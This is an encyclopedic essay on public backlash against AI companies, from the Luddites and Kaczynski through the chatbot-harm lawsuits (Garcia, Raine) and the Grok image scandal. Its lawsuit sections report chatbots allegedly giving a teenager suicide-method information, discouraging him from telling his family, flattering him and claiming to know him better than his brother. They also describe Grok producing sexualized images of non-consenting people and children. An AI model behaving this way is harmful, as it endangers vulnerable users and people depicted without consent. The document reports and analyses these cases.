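# Attacks on technology leaders and the public backlash against AI companies

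## Revolts against technology and its makers, 1811 to 2024

Public hostility toward artificial intelligence (AI) companies and the people who run them has grown since November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and has grown sharply since 2025. Most of it is lawful. People express distrust of the companies in polls, sue them, boycott their products, and campaign against data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. A small number have turned to threats and attacks. The best-known attack is the firebombing of the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Most of the evidence is American, as are most of the companies.

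Backlash, the usual word for organized or widespread opposition of this sort, covers very different conduct. Criticism is argument, however harsh, that a product, a company or a policy is wrong. Protest makes the criticism public, for instance through a march or a strike. Direct action, such as blocking an office door or sabotage, physically obstructs or damages its target. A threat is a statement of intended harm meant to frighten, and is often a crime even if no attack follows. Violence means injuring or killing people, or trying to. The classification of sabotage is disputed. Many police agencies count politically motivated property damage as terrorism, but the political theorist Sean Fleming recounts in *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024) that critics want to reserve the word for attacks on people.

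Anti-technology extremism is the belief that people must destroy technology, combined with support for using violence to do it. This is much narrower than dislike of AI. Someone who thinks AI companies endanger everyone alive and protests outside their offices with a placard is a critic rather than an extremist.

A few companies and a few men draw most of the hostility. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, and Dario Amodei is its chief executive. Google builds its Gemini models at Google DeepMind, a laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, and Sundar Pichai runs Google. Mark Zuckerberg founded and still controls Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and also develops AI. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In 2023 he started a rival, xAI, which makes the chatbot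 Grok and now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. He also runs the carmaker Tesla.

### The Luddites

People have attacked new machines and the men who profited from them since at least the 1810s. The word Luddite, now a name for anyone who dislikes technology, comes from English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1817 and signed their letters with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The modern meaning is misleading. *Writings of the Luddites* (Kevin Binfield, 2004) describes them as skilled artisans who wrecked machines that owners used to push down wages and make inferior goods.

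The revolt started among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, most of whom worked in their villages on rented knitting frames. Merchants called hosiers gave out the work and paid by the piece. By 1811 trade was collapsing under wartime blockades, food was expensive after two bad harvests, and piece rates were falling. Some hosiers had also begun to use wide frames to knit flat cloth, which they cut up and sewed into cheap stockings. Knitters had long accepted the same wide frames for making pantaloons, as Adrian Randall points out in *'Engines of Mischief'* (2006). They objected to the cut-up stockings because women and apprentices could make them with little training, and because the knitters considered them a fraud on the buyer. They wanted the old piece rates, and stockings knitted to shape. Many believed that a royal charter of Charles II entitled them to destroy frames that produced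 deceitful work.

Their choice of targets followed from these demands. In early 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold took the jack-wires out of offending frames, which stopped the machines without lasting damage. When the hosiers would not compromise, a crowd there smashed fifty frames on March 11. In November gunfire from a hosier's house at Bulwell killed one of the attackers. The others forced their way in and broke every wide frame but left the standard ones intact, though they also smashed the furniture in revenge. Randall finds the same pattern in the knitters' published list of firms that had agreed to raise pay, which implied that those firms' property would be safe. Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot".

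A Nottingham magistrate, Robert Baker, saw it much the same way at the time. In a letter of February 1812, included in the National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, he named resentment of hosiers who underpaid as the main motive and reported that frame-breakers at Clifton sent back some cloth that one of them had taken. The Luddites usually chose their targets carefully, but Baker admitted that he could find no motive for some attacks. A reward poster from the same winter describes how masked men broke five frames at a house in Lenton, even though all five were being worked at the full price.

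In Yorkshire the Luddites objected more directly to the machine itself. Croppers finished woolen cloth by trimming its surface with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, and the new shearing frame required far less skill. Even so, when Luddites came to James Brook's workshop at Honley, they smashed his one shearing frame, which he had already taken apart in fear of them, and left his other shears alone. By April 1812 most small workshops had given up their frames, but the large mills had not. William Cartwright had fortified his mill at Rawfolds and stationed soldiers inside, and the defenders beat off a night assault in which two attackers were fatally wounded.

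After that defeat, some of the croppers decided to kill the owners. Someone shot at Cartwright on April 18 and missed. On April 28, gunmen ambushed William Horsfall as he rode home from Huddersfield market, according to a trial report from *The Times* reprinted in Yorkshire Almanac's *28 April 1812*. Randall dates the ambush to April 27. Horsfall owned a mill at Marsden, where he had installed shearing frames in 1807 and set up cannon for defense. He had allegedly boasted that he would ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood. He died 38 hours after the shooting, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *30th April 1812* (2012). The *Leeds Mercury* wrote at the time that his enemies had attacked his person because his premises were "too well defended to justify an attack on his property". Three men in their early twenties, George Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith, went on trial at York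 on January 6, 1813. They were executed two days later, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *8th January 1813* (2013).

The government first responded with a new law. Frame-breaking already carried up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, and in early 1812 Parliament made it a capital crime, over the objections of Lord Byron and others. The Act was of little use to prosecutors. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that his informants would stop talking if their evidence could hang a neighbor. Informants also had reason to fear their neighbors. In a proclamation of December 1811, which appears in the National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, the writer promised death to anyone who gave information. Troops mattered more than the Act. General Maitland had some 7,000 men around Manchester alone, and one estimate that Randall cites puts the total, including local militia,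 at perhaps 35,000. Magistrates ran spies, made night arrests and probably tortured suspects. Seventeen men were hanged in 1813.

Force was only part of the reason the movement ended. Binfield also credits the repeal of the trade restrictions, some concessions on wages and machinery, and cheaper food. Since relief and repression came at about the same time, it is hard to separate their effects. Horsfall's murder did not help the croppers. The campaign against the mills gave way to raids for guns and money, and the large mills kept using their shearing frames.

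### Kaczynski and the case against all technology

The Luddites wanted better terms from their employers, whereas Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician, wanted industrial society to end. He entered Harvard at 16 and taught at the University of California, Berkeley, before leaving academic life in 1969. He then built a cabin in Montana without electricity or plumbing. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23. Investigators named him the Unabomber because his early targets were universities and airlines.

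The victims listed in Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* include the president of United Airlines, a timber lobbyist and an advertising executive, but also a secretary at Vanderbilt University and Hugh Scrutton, a Sacramento computer store owner who in 1985 was the first to die. David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist, lost the use of his right hand. Few of these people had real power over the direction of technology.

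In 1995 Kaczynski offered to stop if newspapers would print his 35,000-word essay, "Industrial Society and Its Future", and *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* did so. It argues that people need to work toward goals that take effort and to reach a fair share of them, a process he called the power process. In his account, earlier peoples met this need by finding food and shelter, but industry has made survival so easy that people fall back on unsatisfying substitutes such as hobbies, sport, research and activism. Large organizations also require their members to suppress anger, favoritism and other natural impulses. Kaczynski blamed this combination for depression, anxiety and many other problems. He saw no point in reforming technology piece by piece because he regarded it as a single system that nobody controls, not even the people nominally in charge.

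Kaczynski's argument is weakest where it attributes widespread unhappiness to a single cause. Depression has many causes, and there are no surveys of how hunter-gatherers felt ten thousand years ago. The bombings also fit the theory badly, because if executives and scientists are only parts of a machine that runs itself, killing a few of them changes nothing. Kaczynski more or less conceded this in a 1971 journal entry. He wrote that he wanted revenge on the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment, but since that was impossible, "I have to content myself with just a little revenge."

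A court-appointed psychiatrist diagnosed Kaczynski with paranoid schizophrenia, but Fleming, who read the journals and letters that the FBI took from the cabin, finds little evidence of delusions. He argues that psychology may explain why Kaczynski became violent but cannot explain why he targeted scientists and businessmen instead of officials or personal enemies. Fleming also rejects the common label "ecoterrorist". Kaczynski did value wild nature, but chiefly as a place where people could be free of control, and he tried to steer environmental groups toward fighting computers and genetic engineering.

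Kaczynski's brother David recognized the arguments and phrasing in the published essay, which led federal agents to arrest Kaczynski on April 3, 1996. He pleaded guilty rather than let his lawyers present him as insane, and received four life sentences. By the time he died in prison in 2023, he had a following. Anders Breivik, who committed the 2011 attacks in Norway, copied passages from the essay. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* traces its use by both anarchists and neo-Nazis, although Kaczynski rejected the eco-fascists.

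### The techlash

Few Americans shared Kaczynski's view of computers, and internet companies were popular for most of the 2000s. Public trust in the largest of them fell during the 2010s, which journalists called the techlash. An early sign was a dispute about rent. On December 9, 2013, housing activists in San Francisco's Mission District stopped one of the private double-decker coaches that took Google employees to work. *Google Bus Blockades for a Right to the City*, an account by the organizer Leslie Dreyer, calls the coaches the most striking visible symbol of the industry's effect on the city. Protesters in Oakland and Seattle adopted the tactic.

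The grievance was real. Fortune (2013) reported that the average rent in San Francisco's large apartment complexes had risen nearly 12% in a year, to $3,096 a month, and that evictions were at a 12-year high. But it was landlords who were evicting tenants, helped by the Ellis Act, a California law that let them get around rent control. According to *Fortune*, protesters targeted buses full of Google and Apple employees because the buses were likely to make the evening news, while landlords and the Ellis Act were not. Binfield similarly argues that the Luddites, whose troubles also came from war and bad harvests, attacked machines because machines were the easiest targets to reach.

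Most of the blockades were peaceful and brief, though someone broke a window on a Google bus in Oakland. Rebecca Solnit, in the London Review of Books, described a young Google employee who started dancing with a protester's sign, apparently thinking everyone was at the same party. Protesters also targeted an individual employee. In January 2014 they went to the home of Anthony Levandowski, a Google engineer who worked on self-driving cars, though nobody hurt him. They accused him of building "an unconscionable world of surveillance, control and automation", and their flyers added that he was "also your neighbour", according to a report carried by ZNetwork.

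The Cambridge Analytica scandal did the most to spread the distrust beyond the Bay Area. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the firm, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, held data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Around 300,000 people had installed a personality quiz, and Facebook's rules at the time let the quiz's maker collect information about their friends as well. Facebook put the number affected at up to 87 million. It is doubtful that the data swayed any votes. People were angry that Facebook had passed on details of their lives without asking, and had known of the breach since 2015 without telling them. Zuckerberg apologized to Congress, and in 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, but he kept control of the company.

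### Hostility to generative AI, 2022 to 2024

Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request, quickly revived the complaint that technology companies take things without asking. Developers train these systems on enormous collections of human work, adjusting the model until it can predict what comes next in a text or reconstruct a picture from noise. Much of that work was copyrighted, and the developers had mostly not asked for permission. In January 2023 three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The comedian Sarah Silverman and other writers sued OpenAI and Meta that summer. The Authors Guild and novelists including John Grisham and George R. R. Martin sued OpenAI in September, and *The New York Times* sued it in December.

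The plaintiffs complained that the companies had copied their work and that the resulting product could do their jobs, in some cases in their own style. The law treats these complaints separately. The companies answered that training is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a license, because a model learns patterns from books and does not republish them. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, held that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. In a separate case that June, another judge ruled for Meta but warned that training on protected work without permission would often be unlawful. Artists who object to the training itself have therefore gained less from the lawsuits than the size of the settlement suggests.

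Hollywood's writers took a different approach by going on strike, though their demands resembled those of Nottingham's stocking knitters. The Writers Guild of America struck from May to September 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, from July to November. AI was one issue among several, along with pay from streaming. The writers sought rules for the use of AI rather than a ban. Under the contract they won, studios may not treat AI-generated text as a writer's work, use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay, or force a writer to use AI. Writers may use AI with the studio's consent. The actors won a right to consent and payment when a studio makes a digital copy of them. Both unions had enough bargaining power to win these terms by striking.

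During the writers' strike, the heads of the leading AI companies gave people a different kind of grievance by warning that AI could cause human extinction. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, declared in a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who had done most to make the technology possible. Until then, the possibility that advanced AI could end humanity had been a concern of a fairly small circle of researchers.

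It is hard to think of another industry whose leaders have signed such a claim about their own product. The signers usually argue that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better for people who worry about the danger to lead. Some critics took the warning for advertising, or for an attempt to get governments to write rules that would burden smaller rivals. Others believed it and asked why the signers were going ahead. The same question applied to Musk, who signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and founded xAI that year. Both readings hurt the companies, because the first implies that they are manipulating the public and the second that they are risking everybody's life without having asked.

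### The killing of Brian Thompson

On the morning of December 4, 2024, a gunman shot Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a hotel in Manhattan. The attack had nothing to do with AI laboratories, but it changed how American executives thought about their own safety more than any other. Police found cartridge cases bearing the words "delay", "deny" and "depose", which echoed a common complaint about how insurers treat claims. Five days later, officers in Pennsylvania arrested Luigi Mangione, then 26, a University of Pennsylvania graduate. He was carrying a handwritten note in which he attacked the health insurance industry and wrote that "it had to be done".

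Many people sympathized with him. Strangers mocked the company's condolences online, and supporters gave more than a million dollars to his legal defense. In an Emerson College poll that month, 68% of voters called the killer's actions unacceptable and 17% called them acceptable. Among voters under 30, 41% called them acceptable and 40% unacceptable. The figure for young voters calls for some caution because Emerson drew part of its sample from an online panel, a method that tends to overstate extreme answers among the young. In a NORC survey, about eight in ten adults held the killer responsible to at least a moderate degree, and about seven in ten also assigned responsibility to insurers' denials of coverage or to their profits. Most people who were angry at the insurers therefore did not endorse the murder.

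On August 14, 2026, Mangione pleaded guilty in federal court to two counts of stalking resulting in death and told the judge that he had shot Thompson and had known it was illegal, as Miller reports in *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month* (2026). The court had earlier dismissed the federal murder charge, which ruled out a death sentence. Judge Margaret Garnett is due to sentence him on December 18, 2026. The advisory guidelines suggest roughly 24 to 30 years, but she may impose life. New York's separate trial for second-degree murder was postponed in August, CBS News reported in *Luigi Mangione's New York trial delayed while prosecutors, defense debate double jeopardy* (2026), and on December 10 Judge Gregory Carro is due to consider the defense's argument that state law forbids a second prosecution for the same act. One former prosecutor told Miller that dismissal of the state charge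 was highly improbable, while another thought the outcome uncertain.

This case has only weak links to hostility to technology. Mangione reportedly gave Kaczynski's essay four stars on Goodreads. UnitedHealth was also facing a 2023 lawsuit in which families alleged that it had used a faulty algorithm to cut off care for elderly patients. But Mangione's stated quarrel was with health insurance. The case matters for AI mainly because it showed that a large minority of the public might excuse the murder of an executive.

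### How far the comparison with AI holds

Horsfall, Scrutton and Thompson died because their killers could not reach a larger target. Horsfall's mill had cannon, Kaczynski wrote that the establishment as a whole was beyond him, and one man cannot bring down an insurance system. An AI company fits this pattern well. It can copy its software from one data center to another, so breaking a machine accomplishes much less than it did in 1811, while its chief executive is famous and has a home that can be attacked. Attacks on AI leaders also resemble earlier ones, at least those by the Luddites and Mangione, in drawing public sympathy for the attackers. The *Leeds Mercury* attributed the Luddites' persistence to approval among "the lower classes", and for months the authorities in Yorkshire could not get anyone to identify the men who attacked Rawfolds.

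Opponents of AI resemble the Luddites less in what they want. A Nottingham hosier could satisfy his knitters by paying the old price, and some hosiers did. No single concession would satisfy the people who are angry about AI. An illustrator wants payment, a family living beside a planned data center wants it built elsewhere, and someone who fears extinction wants AI development to stop. Most of them have never worked for the AI companies and so cannot strike against them, whereas Hollywood's writers could bargain because they had an employer to bargain with. Most Luddites could not vote, and the law forbade them to form unions. Opponents of AI in a democracy can vote, organize and sue, so much of the excuse that historians have sometimes made for the frame-breakers does not apply to them.

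Horsfall, Kaczynski and Mangione are famous because people died, so their cases also cannot show how often anger at an industry turns lethal. A count by the researcher Michael Loadenthal, which Fleming cites, is a better guide. Loadenthal studied 11,562 illegal acts associated with the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010. Four were fatal, and Kaczynski committed three of those.

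## Harm to chatbot users and the first lawsuits, 2024 to 2026

Artists and writers had already accused AI companies of taking their work. In October 2024, a mother in Florida accused one of helping to cause her son's death, and other families later made similar accusations. People could understand the families' anger without knowing about copyright or machine learning, and many parents had reason to pay attention. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72% had tried an AI companion at least once. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after the reporter asked about it. In September, several parents testified in Congress. One mother, who had previously sued anonymously, told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that her autistic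 son had suffered grooming and psychological abuse through Character.AI, an app rated for ages 12 and over.

The lawsuits also directed this anger at individual men. Megan Garcia, the mother in Florida, sued both founders of Character.AI. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son died in California, sued Sam Altman as well as OpenAI.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide on February 28, 2024, at age 14. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, where users design characters and a language model writes the characters' replies. He had allegedly fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and may have read its last replies as encouragement to die.

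In *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, Garcia (2024) blamed the app's design. She alleged that the company had made its characters seem human so that children would confide in them, had exposed her son to sexual conversations, and had used his data to train its models. She also alleged that it had marketed the app as suitable for children under 13 until about the summer of 2024 and had not adequately warned parents. Google was a defendant because the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on similar chatbots there. In Garcia's account, Google considered the technology too risky to release under its own name, so the two men left in 2021 and released it themselves. In August 2024, Google made a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's models and rehire the founders.

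Character.AI asked the court in January 2025 to dismiss the case. It argued that Garcia's claims "would impose liability for expressive content" and violate the rights of millions of users, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Google denied any role in the death.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let all but one of the claims go forward, dismissing the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. A judge at this stage has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish why Setzer died. Conway held that the app could count as a product and declined, for the time being, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also allowed Garcia to pursue Google, both as the supplier of a component and for allegedly aiding Character.AI. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction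 Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the reasoning about Google might make any company that supplies a language model liable for whatever other developers build with it.

On January 7, 2026, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia before a jury heard her case, and they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. They did not immediately disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

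Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. Its announcement mentioned "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Besides facing lawsuits, the company had struggled to earn revenue and had lost its founders and dozens of employees to Google (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Shazeer, one of the founders, now works at OpenAI. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, so anyone with an unsettled claim will probably have to wait.

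### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, and discouraged him from letting his family discover his plans. In one reply, the chatbot claimed to know him better than his brother did.

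The Raines' most specific allegations concern OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT, which originally told it to refuse requests about self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before releasing the model GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction not to end the conversation and to give users "a space" to feel heard. In February 2025, the Raines say, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and told the model to take extra care instead. Their son's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. They also blame GPT-4o's memory of personal details, its human mannerisms, and its sycophancy, or tendency to agree with and flatter users.

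OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death. The company argued that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. OpenAI also pointed to its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures, as Gizmodo described. The argument from the terms is much weaker than the one about his history, because teenagers can generally withdraw from contracts they sign and manufacturers are expected under product law to plan for foreseeable misuse. The argument about his history is serious, but OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check which side describes them more fairly.

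Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four from families over deaths and three from living users who blamed ChatGPT for psychological harm. The Raines' case has moved slowly. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined it with eleven others, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also paused all twelve until a judge was appointed to manage them. According to an article on Mondaq later in 2026, the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed Raine a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death.

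Later suits involve a wider range of injuries. One of the twelve comes from the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule that ChatGPT had allegedly drawn up for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The same month, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four new cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expected them to join the combined proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count a dozen earlier complaints from the same group and note that nine states have now brought their own suits.

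### What a plaintiff has to prove

Garcia and the Raines both sued under strict product liability and negligence, the two main claims an injured person can bring against an American manufacturer. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injury even if it was careful. Under negligence, the plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty of care and failed to meet it.

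AI companies deny that a chatbot is a product. Product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two readers who had become critically ill after trusting an encyclopedia of mushrooms, holding that the information in a book is not a product. Conway tried to preserve this distinction by treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia complained about the app, such as its lack of age checks, but not where she complained about the ideas its characters expressed. Goldman calls the distinction nonsensical because nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what it does. He also argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the government is not allowed to require websites to check ages. That argument became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court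 upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, though the decision does not settle the matter for chatbots.

A plaintiff who loses on this point can still win the case. The California judge handling lawsuits over social media rejected the product liability claims in 2023 but let the negligence claims continue, as she recounts in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). A negligence claim, however, requires showing that the company had a duty of care, which can be difficult. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that it encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This reply is less persuasive when the victim is a user who described his intentions to the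 chatbot for months.

A California jury may find a design defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. It helps a plaintiff to point to a safer alternative, and the Raines point to both OpenAI's own earlier rule and the technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material. They say OpenAI chose not to apply that technology to self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The rule that OpenAI adopted in place of the earlier one has a respectable defense, because a flat refusal can leave somebody in crisis with nobody to talk to. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which is the failure the Raines allege.

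A missing warning can also be a defect. Garcia argued that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. Goldman asks whether a parent who did not use the app would have seen a warning inside it. She might have seen one in the app store, where the age rating instead suggested the app was safe.

Causation will probably be the hardest thing for plaintiffs to prove. Courts long treated suicide as a free act for which nobody else was responsible, though they have made exceptions. California requires only that a defect be a substantial factor in the harm, so earlier illness does not automatically defeat a claim, but the facts are still hard to establish. The Raines see the rise in their son's messages as evidence that ChatGPT was making him worse, but a teenager who was getting worse for other reasons might also have written more. The transcripts will help both sides, because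 they provide far more evidence than most product cases have by showing what the chatbot wrote at each point, but they can't show what would have happened without it.

Section 230, a 1996 law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. Companies have used it to defeat many lawsuits over social media posts, and OpenAI listed it among its defenses against the Raines. The best argument for applying it to chatbots is that a model responds to a user's prompt by recombining text that people wrote. On Character.AI, users also invent most of the characters. But the law does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information, and a chatbot company's own software composes the sentences. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said it does not cover generative AI.

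Free speech is a better defense. Character.AI's motion, as AEI quotes it, relied on a long line of cases in which courts dismissed claims that media companies' speech had led minors to suicide or homicide. Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Goldman replies that words strung together are what speech means, and that the real question is who is speaking. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that the developers are, because they make expressive choices when they train a model. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that without constitutional protection the government could ban chatbots that criticize it.

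That danger is real, but it does not mean that every claim about a chatbot's words must fail. People can sue over fraud and bad medical advice, which also consist largely of words. A court could protect chatbots against censorship and still hold a company responsible for ignoring a child's repeated statements that he wanted to die. Garcia's settlement left the question open.

A company can also spend heavily on a case it would eventually win. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) points out that plaintiffs who get past the first motions can demand records of design decisions and internal tests. This gives companies a reason to settle early, so a settlement is poor evidence of fault.

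### The social media trials

Juries have already heard a similar theory in cases against Meta and Google. Thousands of young people, parents and school districts have sued social media companies, alleging that features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback were addictive and damaged children's mental health. In November 2025 a California judge, Carolyn Kuhl, again rejected the companies' Section 230 defense and sent three cases to trial as tests for the rest, according to *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025). *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (Mekelburg) explains that Kuhl let plaintiffs blame the way a platform worked, but they could not hold a company liable merely for letting harmful posts exist.

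The first plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google negligent, assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The companies had argued that her troubles came from her family life, but the jurors evidently thought the platforms could still be a substantial factor.

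The litigation since then has had mixed results. YouTube settled with a boy in June, shortly before the second trial (Claims Journal, *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children*, 2026). In September, lawyers preparing for the next trials were arguing over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes (Law360, *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). In November, a California appeals court refused to revive claims by four school districts (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

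K.G.M.'s victory is encouraging for the Raines on causation, since a jury found a company responsible despite the plaintiff's difficult history. It helps them less on free speech, because a lawyer can describe endless scrolling without mentioning any post, while the harm that the Raines allege came largely through the content of ChatGPT's replies. Chatbot plaintiffs therefore have more trouble than K.G.M. in separating design from speech, though less trouble with Section 230.

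### How common the harm is

The lawsuits show that some people in severe distress had long and disturbing conversations with chatbots. They cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because lawyers select the most serious cases.

OpenAI published the largest estimate in October 2025. Its automated checks suggested that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With some 800 million weekly users, that came to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures count people who were in distress while they used ChatGPT, not people it harmed. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in distress, even if it does them no harm. In a 2023 federal survey, about one in five American high school students said they had seriously considered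 suicide during the previous year.

Researchers in Denmark searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found 38 whose use of chatbots appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often by worsening delusions. The true number could be much higher, because doctors rarely ask about chatbots. It could also be lower, because some patients may have told a chatbot about delusions they were already developing.

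In a four-week trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or voice and for different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. But participants chose how much to use it, so this result does not show that heavy use caused the loneliness, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

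In August 2025 a team led by the research institute RAND put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. None of the three directly answered the most dangerous questions, but their responses to questions of intermediate risk were inconsistent. The same month, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and judged 53% of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses harmful. Fortune (2025) noted that the RAND team did not test the back-and-forth conversations that are common among young people. OpenAI admits that its safeguards weaken in such conversations. Neither study measured how chatbot responses affect the people who read them.

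There is also some evidence of benefit. In a randomized trial of 210 adults, a therapy chatbot built by clinicians reduced symptoms of depression by about half, a much larger improvement than in people on a waiting list. However, researchers supervised those conversations closely, so the result does not apply to a general chatbot that a teenager uses alone. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. That figure relies on self-report, so it has the same weakness as the stories of harm.

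Chatbots have therefore plausibly contributed to some deaths, but nobody knows how many, or whether they prevent more. A low rate would not excuse the companies in court, since a product can be defective even if it seldom hurts anyone. Public anger does not depend on the rate either, because people have mostly reacted to the transcripts, in which a commercial product seems to encourage a child's despair.

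### Sexualized images made with Grok

The cause of harm is much easier to establish for images. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok, the xAI chatbot built into it, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. Most of the victims had not used Grok, and a short request from someone else was enough to harm them.

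The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had made in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualized, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The researchers did not look at the requests behind the images, so they could not tell how many showed real people who had not consented. Even if only a small share did, Grok made far more such pictures than any individual forger could.

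Musk at first warned that users who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He later said he knew of no naked images of minors. In January 2026 X limited image generation to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for the abuse. Days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI that month over images of herself and argued, like Garcia, that the product was defectively designed. xAI sued her in turn, alleging that she had broken its terms of service. Section 230 should be less of an obstacle for St. Clair than for someone suing over an ordinary post, because xAI's own software made the pictures.

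### What the companies changed

Character.AI made the most drastic change. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 and start checking ages, and it did both that November. The ban removed the activity that had made the app popular with teenagers, and the company was bankrupt within a year.

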